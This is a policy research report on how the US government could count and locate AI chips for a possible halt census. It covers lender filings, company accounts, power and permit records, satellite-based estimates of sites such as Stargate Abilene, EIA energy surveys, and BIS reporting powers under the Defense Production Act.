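Lenders often know more about a neocloud's chips than its shareholders do. When a company borrows against its GPUs, the lender may have to seize and sell them if the company stops paying, so it has good reason to ask for an equipment list and the right to inspect. The borrower is often a subsidiary that owns the chips and rents them to a particular customer. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023.

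The public part of this paperwork contains much less detail. To protect its claim against other creditors, a lender files a financing statement, often called a UCC filing after the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial laws that US states have adopted. The filing contains the names and addresses of the borrower and lender and a description of the collateral. The description can be as broad as "all assets," and the lender doesn't have to give the number of chips, their value or their location.

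If a rack of chips in Texas belongs to a subsidiary registered in Delaware, the lender would normally file notice of its claim on the chips in Delaware, so a search of Texas records would miss it. States index these filings by borrower, so the searcher also needs the subsidiary's name. A filing normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it, but it can remain on record after the company has repaid the loan.

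Listed companies generally have to attach important loan agreements to their SEC filings. They may redact sensitive terms and can often omit the schedules, which would normally list the equipment. The filing may then show only the size of the loan, which is a poor guide to the number of chips. CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan would have bought about 68,000 H100s at $34,000 each, but the company had only 53,000 GPUs of all kinds at the end of 2023. Borrowers may draw such loans over time and spend part of the money on networking and other equipment.

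Financing statements are still useful for finding owners. Hyperscalers have mostly paid for chips with cash and unsecured debt, so few of their chips would appear in these records. Neoclouds borrow against their chips more often, and many publish no accounts. A government could use the filings to identify borrowers and lenders, then require the lenders to hand over their equipment lists.

Guarantees can reveal more about a site than ordinary loans do. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments by an OpenAI affiliate at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia's quarterly report names the landlord, SB Energy, and gives the planned capacity as about 4.25 gigawatts. With few exceptions, the site may use only Nvidia hardware. The first phase won't be ready until Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. The site could run about 1.9 million B300s at 2,258 W each, but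 it will probably open with newer models.

More chips may soon belong to investors instead of the companies that run them. Nvidia has signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If investors buy the chips and lease them out, those companies' accounts will show lease payments instead of equipment purchases. Estimates based on capital spending would then miss those chips unless researchers also counted the leases.

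### What Anthropic's filing shows about renting

The accounts of a company that rents hardware reveal little about that hardware, as Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public shows. Fortune reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total covers years of payments, some for hardware that suppliers may not have built yet, so dividing it by a chip price would not give the number of chips Anthropic uses now.

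Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that rents for short periods can gain or lose access to many chips between two quarterly reports. The chips belong in the accounts of companies such as Amazon and Google.

Anthropic would own the TPUs it buys directly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic placed $21 billion in orders with Broadcom for TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026. At the estimated $9,800 to $14,700 that Google pays per chip, that would buy 1.4 to 2.1 million chips. But Broadcom's chief executive has mentioned supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. The orders may include complete racks, run beyond 2026 or carry a higher price than Google pays. The number of chips can't be determined from the public dollar figure alone, but it could be from Anthropic's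 delivery records.

### Nvidia's missed filing

On December 4, 2026, Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file its 10-Q for the quarter to October 25 on time. *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company planned to file within the five-day extension, which runs to December 9. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nvidia had still not filed on December 7.

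Nvidia had already published the quarter's main results on November 17. The missing document would normally contain the detailed notes on customers, commitments, leases and guarantees that this kind of research relies on.

Nvidia said that it had found material weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting. These are flaws in a company's procedures for preventing and catching accounting errors, serious enough that a significant error could get through. Senior managers had not reported relationships that company policy required them to disclose, and staff had not passed hotline complaints to higher management. Nvidia said that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top."

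Nvidia also withdrew its conclusions that its controls were effective, which covered its annual report for the year to January 2026 and the next two quarterly reports. Investors should no longer rely on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, about those controls either. But Second Order by TKN reports that, according to Nvidia's notice, the weaknesses caused no misstatement in past financial statements.

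There is no public evidence so far that Nvidia's sales figures are wrong. The assurance comes from the company whose controls failed, and its investigation isn't finished. But Nvidia's customers and suppliers keep their own records of the same transactions, so a large invented sale would be hard to hide.

The review of Nvidia's shipments is more relevant to locating chips. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) says the company is re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules and whether they affect its accounts. The board's investigation, which began on November 8, also covers possible export violations and the chief executive's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider with the unexplained gap in its chip holdings.

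If chips from a real, correctly priced sale went somewhere other than their declared destination, Nvidia's revenue would still be right, but its estimate of how much hardware bought by Taiwanese companies ended up with American and European customers would be too high. Taiwanese companies provided $30.3 billion of the October quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue. If, hypothetically, a tenth of that hardware had gone to undeclared destinations, the error would be about $3 billion, or less than 3% of the quarter's revenue. That would be serious for export enforcement but would change an estimate of the American total only slightly.

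## What power, permit and tax records and satellite images show about where chips run

A large AI data center needs electricity, cooling equipment, backup generators and building permission, and its owner usually wants tax breaks. Obtaining these creates records tied to a particular piece of land, which can supply the address that sales, customs and company records usually lack. The records rarely mention chips, so researchers have to infer the number from a site's power capacity. By December 2026 Epoch AI had used such evidence to locate an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute.

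### Records tied to a place

The rules vary by state and county, but this is the usual pattern:

| Record | Who holds it | Public? | What a halt census could take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility connection agreement | Utility and customer, sometimes the grid operator | Usually not | Address, maximum power, start date |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Usually | Address, facility owner, size of generators and turbines |
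| Building permit | City or county | Usually, but not always online | Address, floor plans, planned completion date |
| Sales-tax exemption | State tax or development agency | Sometimes the approved companies, rarely their purchases | Site, and sometimes its owner, operator or tenant |
| Property-tax declaration | County assessor | Usually only the assessed value | Address, cost and age of equipment |

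A connection agreement would be the best evidence of how much power a site can draw from the grid. But companies treat most data on data center energy use as proprietary, according to Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. Connection requests are a poor substitute because some of the projects are speculative. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. Even for real projects, the Department of Energy saw a need in October 2026 to "continuously track whether a project enters into service" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

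PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, is creating a registry that could help show where chips run. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that the registry will list new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, along with their location, their service area and whether they have their own power supply. PJM wants the list so it can cut these customers' power during shortages, which does not require knowing what equipment they run.

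Data centers need air permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, companies often install enough generator capacity to power the whole site, but increasingly install less at the largest AI data centers. The capacity on gas turbine permits can also differ from the power a site can use. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle equips for OpenAI, permit documents list turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. When the developer, Crusoe, finished installing them in January 2026, the two buildings in operation could use about 294 MW. All eight buildings together can use about 1,176 MW, and the rest of their power has to come from the grid or from more turbines.

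Building permits describe what a company plans to build and when it expects to finish. A Texas state filing for Abilene describes the fitting-out of four data halls, and Epoch AI uses the filing's completion date, December 24, 2025, as the date the second building began full operation. The permits for the third and fourth buildings gave a completion date of March 2026, but the buildings were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

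Tax records are more directly tied to the chips. Many states waive sales tax on equipment for qualifying data centers. Texas issues separate registration numbers to a qualifying site's owner, operator and occupant, and a buyer who claims the exemption gives the seller a certificate. That certificate can link an invoice for servers to a registered site. But tax agencies generally keep purchase information confidential, and states without a sales tax, such as Oregon, have no exemption to record.

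In Texas, businesses file property-tax declarations each year for the equipment they have in a county on January 1, and the county keeps these confidential. A government could estimate the number of chips by dividing the declared cost by a price per chip, with the same errors as in estimates from company accounts. Ohio does not tax most business equipment, so there is no comparable record for sites there, such as Meta's Prometheus. Negotiated tax breaks are often easier to find. For example, Epoch AI used a public tax abatement agreement to research Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

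### From a satellite image to a number of chips

An entry in Epoch AI's site database, the AI Data Centers explorer, may cover several buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are generally less than 10 kilometers apart.

Researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, then search satellite images for the exact location. After a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land in Madison County and found buildings that resembled those at Amazon's Indiana site. They distinguish data centers from warehouses by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

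The cooling equipment is also the basis for estimating power. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to be close to its power capacity. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

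IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power for computing equipment, including servers and networking. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's maximum power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others.

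A Google building in Omaha provides a good test of the model. The model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling from the building's seven cooling towers, which have two 5.5-meter fans each. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so this flow implies 211.7 MW.

The last two steps convert power into chips, and chips into H100 equivalents:

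Number of chips = IT power / IT power needed per chip

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's rate. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it assumes the types the owner was acquiring about one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. Estimates for such sites therefore depend partly on sales data, so they are a weaker check on those data.

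### The calculation for Stargate Abilene

The chips at Abilene are unusually easy to count because Crusoe disclosed that each building would have 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. If they are B200s, at about 2,080 W each, they need 104 MW, close to the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe reported. A B200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly 2.5 times the H100's rate, so each building would have about 127,000 H100e.

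For total facility power, Epoch AI had six sources, with values from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The rest is multiplication:

| Buildings in operation | GPUs | IT power | Total facility power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 103 MW | 147 MW | 127,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 206 MW | 294 MW | 255,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 412 MW | 588 MW | 509,000 |
| 8 | 400,000 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,019,000 |

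Epoch AI first estimated about 590 MW and 510,000 H100e for March 2026, which matches the row for four buildings. But the current version of its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists only two buildings in operation that month, with 206 MW of IT power and 255,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's first estimate counted two buildings as operational too early. Satellite images from March 24 showed that the third and fourth buildings looked complete, and *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted them as operational on April 17. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI then moved the date for both buildings to late May, which was still too early if Cleanview is right about June. An estimate could therefore have the right number of chips per building and still be off by a factor of two in the total for a given date.

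The latest figure, 1,019,000 H100e for the site, has the same problem. In September Oracle said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had gone to the customer, which confirms about 764,000 H100e. The other quarter depends on Epoch AI's date for the last two buildings, November 1, which it chose because it expects them to take as long as Building 3 did.

Drones with thermal cameras can provide better evidence, since running equipment is hot. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, reported in *Vulcan Weekly Research* that it had used them to confirm that the first two buildings at Abilene were operating.

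Mistaking total facility power for IT power causes a different error. The 590 MW was total facility power, and dividing it by 2,080 W as if it were IT power would give about 284,000 GPUs in four buildings instead of 200,000. The same mistake affected the earlier check on CoreWeave's fleet. Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, which raises the adjusted CoreWeave total to about 855,000 H100e, or 9% above Epoch AI's main estimate instead of below it.

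Confusing GB200 boards with B200 GPUs can also double a count, because each board contains two GPUs. heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives an expected total of 400,000 GB200 boards at Abilene, or 800,000 GPUs. That total is very unlikely, because 800,000 B200s would need about 1,660 MW of IT power, twice what the finished site has.

Most sites have no disclosed chip count, so estimates for them are less certain. Epoch AI's cooling model has produced estimates of 77% to 118% of reference values, and its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For two buildings like Abilene's, that range would be 182,000 to 357,000 H100e, not counting any error in identifying the chip type. Mistaking the kind of cooling can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater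 site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

### How much the explorer covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the explorer, under its earlier name, with 13 large American sites. These sites had about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By the end of March 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, or 26%, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The list grew to 75 sites in early August and 86 in mid-September, when Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 44% of world compute.

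Part of that growth came from construction at sites already on the list. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the small rise since September is within the margin of error.

The explorer probably covers the United States better than the world as a whole, since most of the listed sites are American. If nine-tenths of the listed compute is in the United States, then out of every 100 units of world compute, the explorer would cover about 41 of the country's 72 units, or 57%. The interval is wide enough that the true share could be under 40% or close to 100%.

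Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the data, attributes this small number to the limits of open sources.

### Small sites, shared buildings and converted halls

Epoch AI prioritizes large sites but warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. If they used Blackwell chips, fifty sites with 20 MW of IT power each could together have 1.2 million H100e, more than all of Abilene. PJM's registry would also omit these sites. A new site just under the registry's 50 MW threshold could have about 43,000 H100e, at Abilene's ratios.

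The permits and power supply of a shared building don't reveal which tenant has which chips. QTS, a company that leases data center space to others, owns one such building in Atlanta. According to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, xAI had 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s there in February 2025. The evidence was a reference to $700 million of AI hardware in a fact sheet for a county development authority's bonds.

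An older data center may look much the same from outside after a company fills it with AI chips, and the explorer mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta switched it to AI in 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed that five older buildings there contained 129,000 H100s, until an industry expert said those chips were elsewhere. The expert also said a tent-like building was not for AI. Removing all six buildings cut the estimate for the finished site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

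Even an accurate power figure doesn't show how much of the power is for AI chips rather than ordinary servers. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio have more than 1 GW of capacity, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Some buildings, such as those with Amazon's standard design, are hard to measure at all because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can contain tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

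### What federal energy surveys ask

In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA 2026). It found 196 companies operating data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site.

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the administrator of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) listed the topics of its pilot surveys: annual electricity use, on-site generation, type of data center, year of construction, floor area, cooling, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and "server metrics." The agency planned to ask each respondent only some of the questions (EIA 2026). The pilots were meant to prepare for a mandatory national survey.

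The EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, with about 1,400 responses a year. A megawatt is enough for only about 480 B200s, so the survey would reach many sites missing from Epoch AI's list. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says it would also cover defined parts of buildings and campuses with shared power and cooling.

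The notice lists no questions and doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer. The EIA would start in 2027 by collecting data for 2026, and it would publish only totals. The law protecting the answers generally limits them to statistical use, so officials enforcing a halt could not simply take the list of sites.

Nothing the EIA has announced would separate AI chips from other equipment. Data on the type of data center might distinguish an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine, but it couldn't separate AI from other uses within a mixed building. "Server metrics" could include a count of servers with AI chips, though the agency hasn't said they will. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) proposes a mandatory survey that would separate electricity used by IT equipment from cooling, and AI training from inference. Data on the electricity used for training would be useful for a halt, but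 it wouldn't give the number or type of chips.

商傳媒 reports that a December 2026 bill would also have the EIA add computing loads to Form EIA-861, its survey of electric utilities. Utilities know their customers' addresses and electricity use, but they may know little about sites that generate their own power. The Institute for Energy Research cites a Cleanview count of 46 data centers with on-site power and a combined capacity of 56 GW. Much of that capacity must not have been built yet, since the 96 sites that Epoch AI listed in November had only 19.6 GW of total facility power.

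Companies may also resist surveys. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners but stopped after two of them sued, calling it rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters.

### Why power limits running chips but not stored ones

A site can't run more chips than its electricity and cooling can support. With 206 MW of IT power, Abilene could run about 99,000 B200s at full load in March 2026, even if Oracle had delivered twice as many. An analyst who knows the chip type can therefore use power capacity to estimate the most computing a site can do. The 103 MW in one Abilene building could run B200s with the computing power of 127,000 H100s, but only about 70,000 actual H100s. Replacing H100s with B200s could therefore raise a site's compute by about 80% without any new power equipment.

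The limit applies less strictly to the number of chips, because an operator can reduce the power each chip draws and run more of them, more slowly, on the same supply. A building can also have cooling and power for chips that haven't arrived, which makes the estimate too high.

Annual electricity use gives a less precise estimate of the number of chips than capacity does. Data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An Abilene building running at 70% would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. Using only that total and the typical range, an analyst would estimate between 44,000 and 58,000 B200s.

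A count based on electricity use would miss chips in a warehouse and racks that an operator has switched off. It would have missed the CoreWeave chips that were waiting for power at the end of 2025. During a halt, a fall in a site's power use would be good evidence that its chips had stopped running, but it would not show whether they were still in the racks or on a truck to another site.

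## What the US government can require chip sellers and owners to report

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) already lets the US government order companies to hand over records, file reports and admit inspectors. That power is broad enough to collect most of the information for a halt census. BIS used it in January 2024 to question leading AI developers, and later proposed quarterly reports on large computing clusters, but doesn't appear to have finished that rule. The power will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it.

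### How BIS industrial surveys work

BIS regularly surveys industries that matter to national defense. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. A survey of AI chip owners might be similar in size, since the EIA found 196 companies operating data centers in just three areas.

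The legal basis is section 705 of the DPA, which gives the power to the President. An executive order passed it to the Commerce Department, and Commerce passed it to BIS. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), section 705 covers:

- reports, which could include a list of the AI chips at each site
- records that companies have to keep
- inspections of books, premises and property
- sworn testimony

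An inspector could therefore walk through a data center in Texas and count the racks, as well as read the owner's asset register.

BIS can demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the DPA, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. A survey of who has AI chips would easily fit that purpose, because the military and its suppliers use AI. A survey meant only to enforce a halt would be easier to challenge. A company could argue that the DPA exists to make sure industry can produce things, and that a halt would do the reverse. The government could reply that the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, and that dangerous AI models threaten it.

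Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large company, at less than a third of what one H100 cost at release. The prison term is a more serious threat to the manager responsible. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

Under federal paperwork law, nobody can be punished for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS has a general approval for its industrial surveys and planned to use it for reports on AI instead of seeking a new one.

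### Who can see the answers

Section 705 prohibits BIS from publishing or disclosing business information from its surveys, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. This strongly protects the information from competitors and reporters, but a president could remove that protection with one decision.

Section 705 restricts who may see the answers but lets BIS use them to carry out the DPA. This makes it more useful for a halt than the rule for the EIA's energy surveys, which generally limits answers to statistical use. But giving the list to foreign inspectors would probably count as disclosure, so the President would first have to make the determination.

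Publishing only totals wouldn't always protect companies' data. If three companies owned nearly all the chips in a category, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn roughly how many the other two had combined.

### Whether the power is in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that don't expire, and section 705 isn't one of them. Congress let the act lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to January 30, 2026, and again to September 30.

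A stopgap spending law set the DPA's current expiration date. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the laws the bill extended. The President signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

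A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would provide a longer extension of the act, through September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Congress has renewed DPA provisions at least 53 times since 1950, so a permanent end is unlikely. A temporary lapse is more plausible, and one lasted from October 1990 until August 1991. If a halt began during a lapse, BIS couldn't use section 705 to demand a list of chips until Congress acted.

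### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The second group had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

BIS started with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The government therefore has, or once had, at least a partial confidential record of who was building frontier models. That record would be of little help in counting chips now, because companies bought most of today's chips after early 2024.

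On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the plan as an extension of BIS's long-running defense surveys.

Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

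- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

The cluster threshold is about 50,500 H100s, using the H100's peak 8-bit rate:

10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500

The proposal didn't specify 8-bit operations. At the H100's 16-bit rate, which is half as fast, the threshold would be about 101,000 chips. At the 8-bit rate, a single building at Stargate Abilene has two and a half times the threshold, and each of the five largest American sites has at least 15 times the threshold. A site with 20 MW of Blackwell chips, at about 25,000 H100e, would have only half the threshold, so none of the fifty such sites in the earlier example would have to report.

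BIS had also changed the definition of a cluster. The executive order's version appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a response to the proposal from a nonprofit that works on risks from AI:

| Feature of a cluster | Executive order, 2023 | BIS proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | 10²⁰ operations per second | The same |
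| Networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | A single data center | No such limit |

The higher networking speed would have made it easier to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company put 100,000 H100s in one building, on two networks of 50,000 with a 200-gigabit link between them. Under the order, they would form one reportable cluster, but under the proposal they would form two, each just too small to report. Dropping the single-site limit would have had the opposite effect, since two distant buildings with a fast enough link could count as one cluster.

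### What companies would have reported

Each quarter, a company would have sent BIS a short email about the activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

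BIS's proposed regulation listed four required topics, mostly about models: training activities and their security, ownership of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. It didn't list chip types, chip numbers or addresses, although BIS could have asked about them and the executive order required reports of the location and computing power of each cluster.

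The wording also did not clearly cover clusters that companies already owned. The trigger for reporting was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, so a company that had bought one years earlier might have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS's explanation of the rule mentioned companies that had already developed clusters, but a census would need the regulation itself to cover every existing chip.

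The rule also might not have covered chips in the United States that a foreign company owned directly, rather than through an American subsidiary. It applied to companies organized under American law, including their branches abroad, and to individuals located in the United States.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time, and expected the system to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each.

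### What happened to the proposal

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. The proposal was still unfinished in November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and BIS doesn't appear to have finalized the rule since.

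The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but didn't change section 705. A president who wanted a chip count could sign a new order, and BIS could send out another survey under the same law as long as Congress keeps it in force.

### A domestic number in China license applications

Since January 2026, applications for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China have included a figure for domestic sales. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets BIS consider these applications case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them. One condition is that exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.

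To show this, an applicant has to tell BIS how many units of that product have been shipped to commercial customers in the United States for end use there. It must supply evidence that it is within the limit, counting from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. It also has to certify, with supporting data, that the exports won't delay American orders.

The regulation sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS's explanation of the rule describes the limit as an amount of product shipped. For a single chip model, both measures give the same limit. If American customers had received a million H200s, the seller could export up to 500,000.

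An outsider can also use the limit to infer minimum domestic sales from exports. If BIS had licensed all of the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong under this rule, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million, or about 4% of the estimated 30 million H100e in the United States.

For a census, the figure has several weaknesses:

| Census field | What the China application adds |
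|---|---|
| Chip type | Model and technical specifications |
| Number | All units shipped to US customers since launch |
| Owner | None |
| Operator | None |
| Address | None, beyond a claim of use in the United States |
| Date | Date of the application |
| Status | None |

The number covers past shipments, so it would include chips that their owners have since scrapped or sold abroad. The rule applies only to chips below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, which leaves out Nvidia's most powerful models. And a company that doesn't want to sell to China doesn't have to file.

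Sales through server makers are harder to count, because Nvidia needs information from the server maker to know which chips went to American data centers. A seller also has a reason to overcount, since every two chips it records as American sales let it export one more. BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include comparing them with the server makers' invoices. The independent laboratory that the rule requires wouldn't help verify the count, because it only tests the performance of the chips being exported.

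### Reporting without a license

BIS's November 2026 rule shows that the agency can require reports on sales it doesn't have to approve. The rule added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts chips going to companies that are based in the United States or have an ultimate parent based there, if certain reporting requirements are met. The exporter, reexporter or company making the transfer has to file the report, according to Morrison Foerster.

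The rack described in the first section, bound for a Malaysian company, needed a license. If an American cloud company were buying it for its own data center in Malaysia, the seller could ship it without a license as long as it reported the shipment to BIS. BIS would get the information without having to review an application first.

The same design would be harder to use inside the United States. A seller that doesn't report its shipments to Malaysia loses its exemption and needs a license. Shipments to Texas don't require a license, so BIS would need a different penalty for failing to report them. Section 705 could provide one, and sellers that already report shipments to Malaysia would have the staff and software to prepare similar reports for Texas.

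The November rule also sets a much lower threshold than the 2024 proposal. It restricts shipments to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than one-sixtieth of the 2024 cluster threshold, so BIS is willing to make companies track fairly small amounts of computing power. But the two rules had different purposes, and asking a foreign data center about its Chinese customers is politically easier than asking every American data center about its chips.

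### Proposals for a domestic registry

The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to go further than its 2024 proposal and create a registry of large groups of AI chips in the United States, including the individual GPUs in each one. Its plan would have collected the same facts from several sides:

- Chip makers would report large purchases and the identity of the buyers.
- Data centers would report chip models, total numbers and combined computing power, with regular updates.
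- AI developers would report which hardware they used for training.
- Owners of large clusters would report significant resales.

This would cover most of the seven census fields, and the overlap would help expose mistakes. If a chip maker reported selling 10,000 chips to a company whose data centers listed only 8,000, BIS would know whom to ask about the other 2,000.

The institute adopted the executive order's threshold but suggested that 10¹⁹ operations per second might be better. A cluster running at 10²⁰ could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days. At 10¹⁹, the run would take just under four months, which is still fast enough to matter. The lower threshold is about 5,050 H100e, so it would also cover the 20 MW sites that the BIS proposal missed.

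Convergence Analysis, a research group, studied a slightly different policy in which companies would register chips when they make them and report each transfer to a new holder. The group cited American arms rules as a precedent, since they already require companies to report transfers of certain military goods. It thought an executive order directing BIS to set up such a system was more likely than a new law, because Congress was gridlocked.

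The two groups disagreed about using the chips themselves to check the registry. The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to plan for hardware that could report a chip's general location, and said much current hardware could already do this. Convergence Analysis thought such features would be hard to build and that owners could probably bypass them. The government could start a registry without settling this, since inspectors can check locations in person.

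Bills in Congress have focused more on exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. As introduced, it would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't create a list of chips in the United States. H.R. 7688, which isn't specifically about chips, would keep the survey power in force but wouldn't require BIS to use it to count them.

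### Objections to a registry

The cost to companies would probably be small compared with the price of the hardware. If 500 companies each spent 333 hours a year on reports, as in BIS's 2024 estimate, at $100 an hour, they would spend about $17 million in total, roughly the price of 490 H100s. The estimate may be too high for a chip count, because it included questions about safety tests. It may also be too low for a company that has to reconcile serial numbers across dozens of sites. Sellers and server makers already keep most of this information for billing and warranties.

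The government's own costs are a bigger worry. Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce a registry without more money from Congress. The group expected the work to be manageable partly because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. But a registry based only on Nvidia's and AMD's sales would now miss Google's TPUs, which alone made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Google, Amazon and Broadcom would still keep the list of suppliers short.

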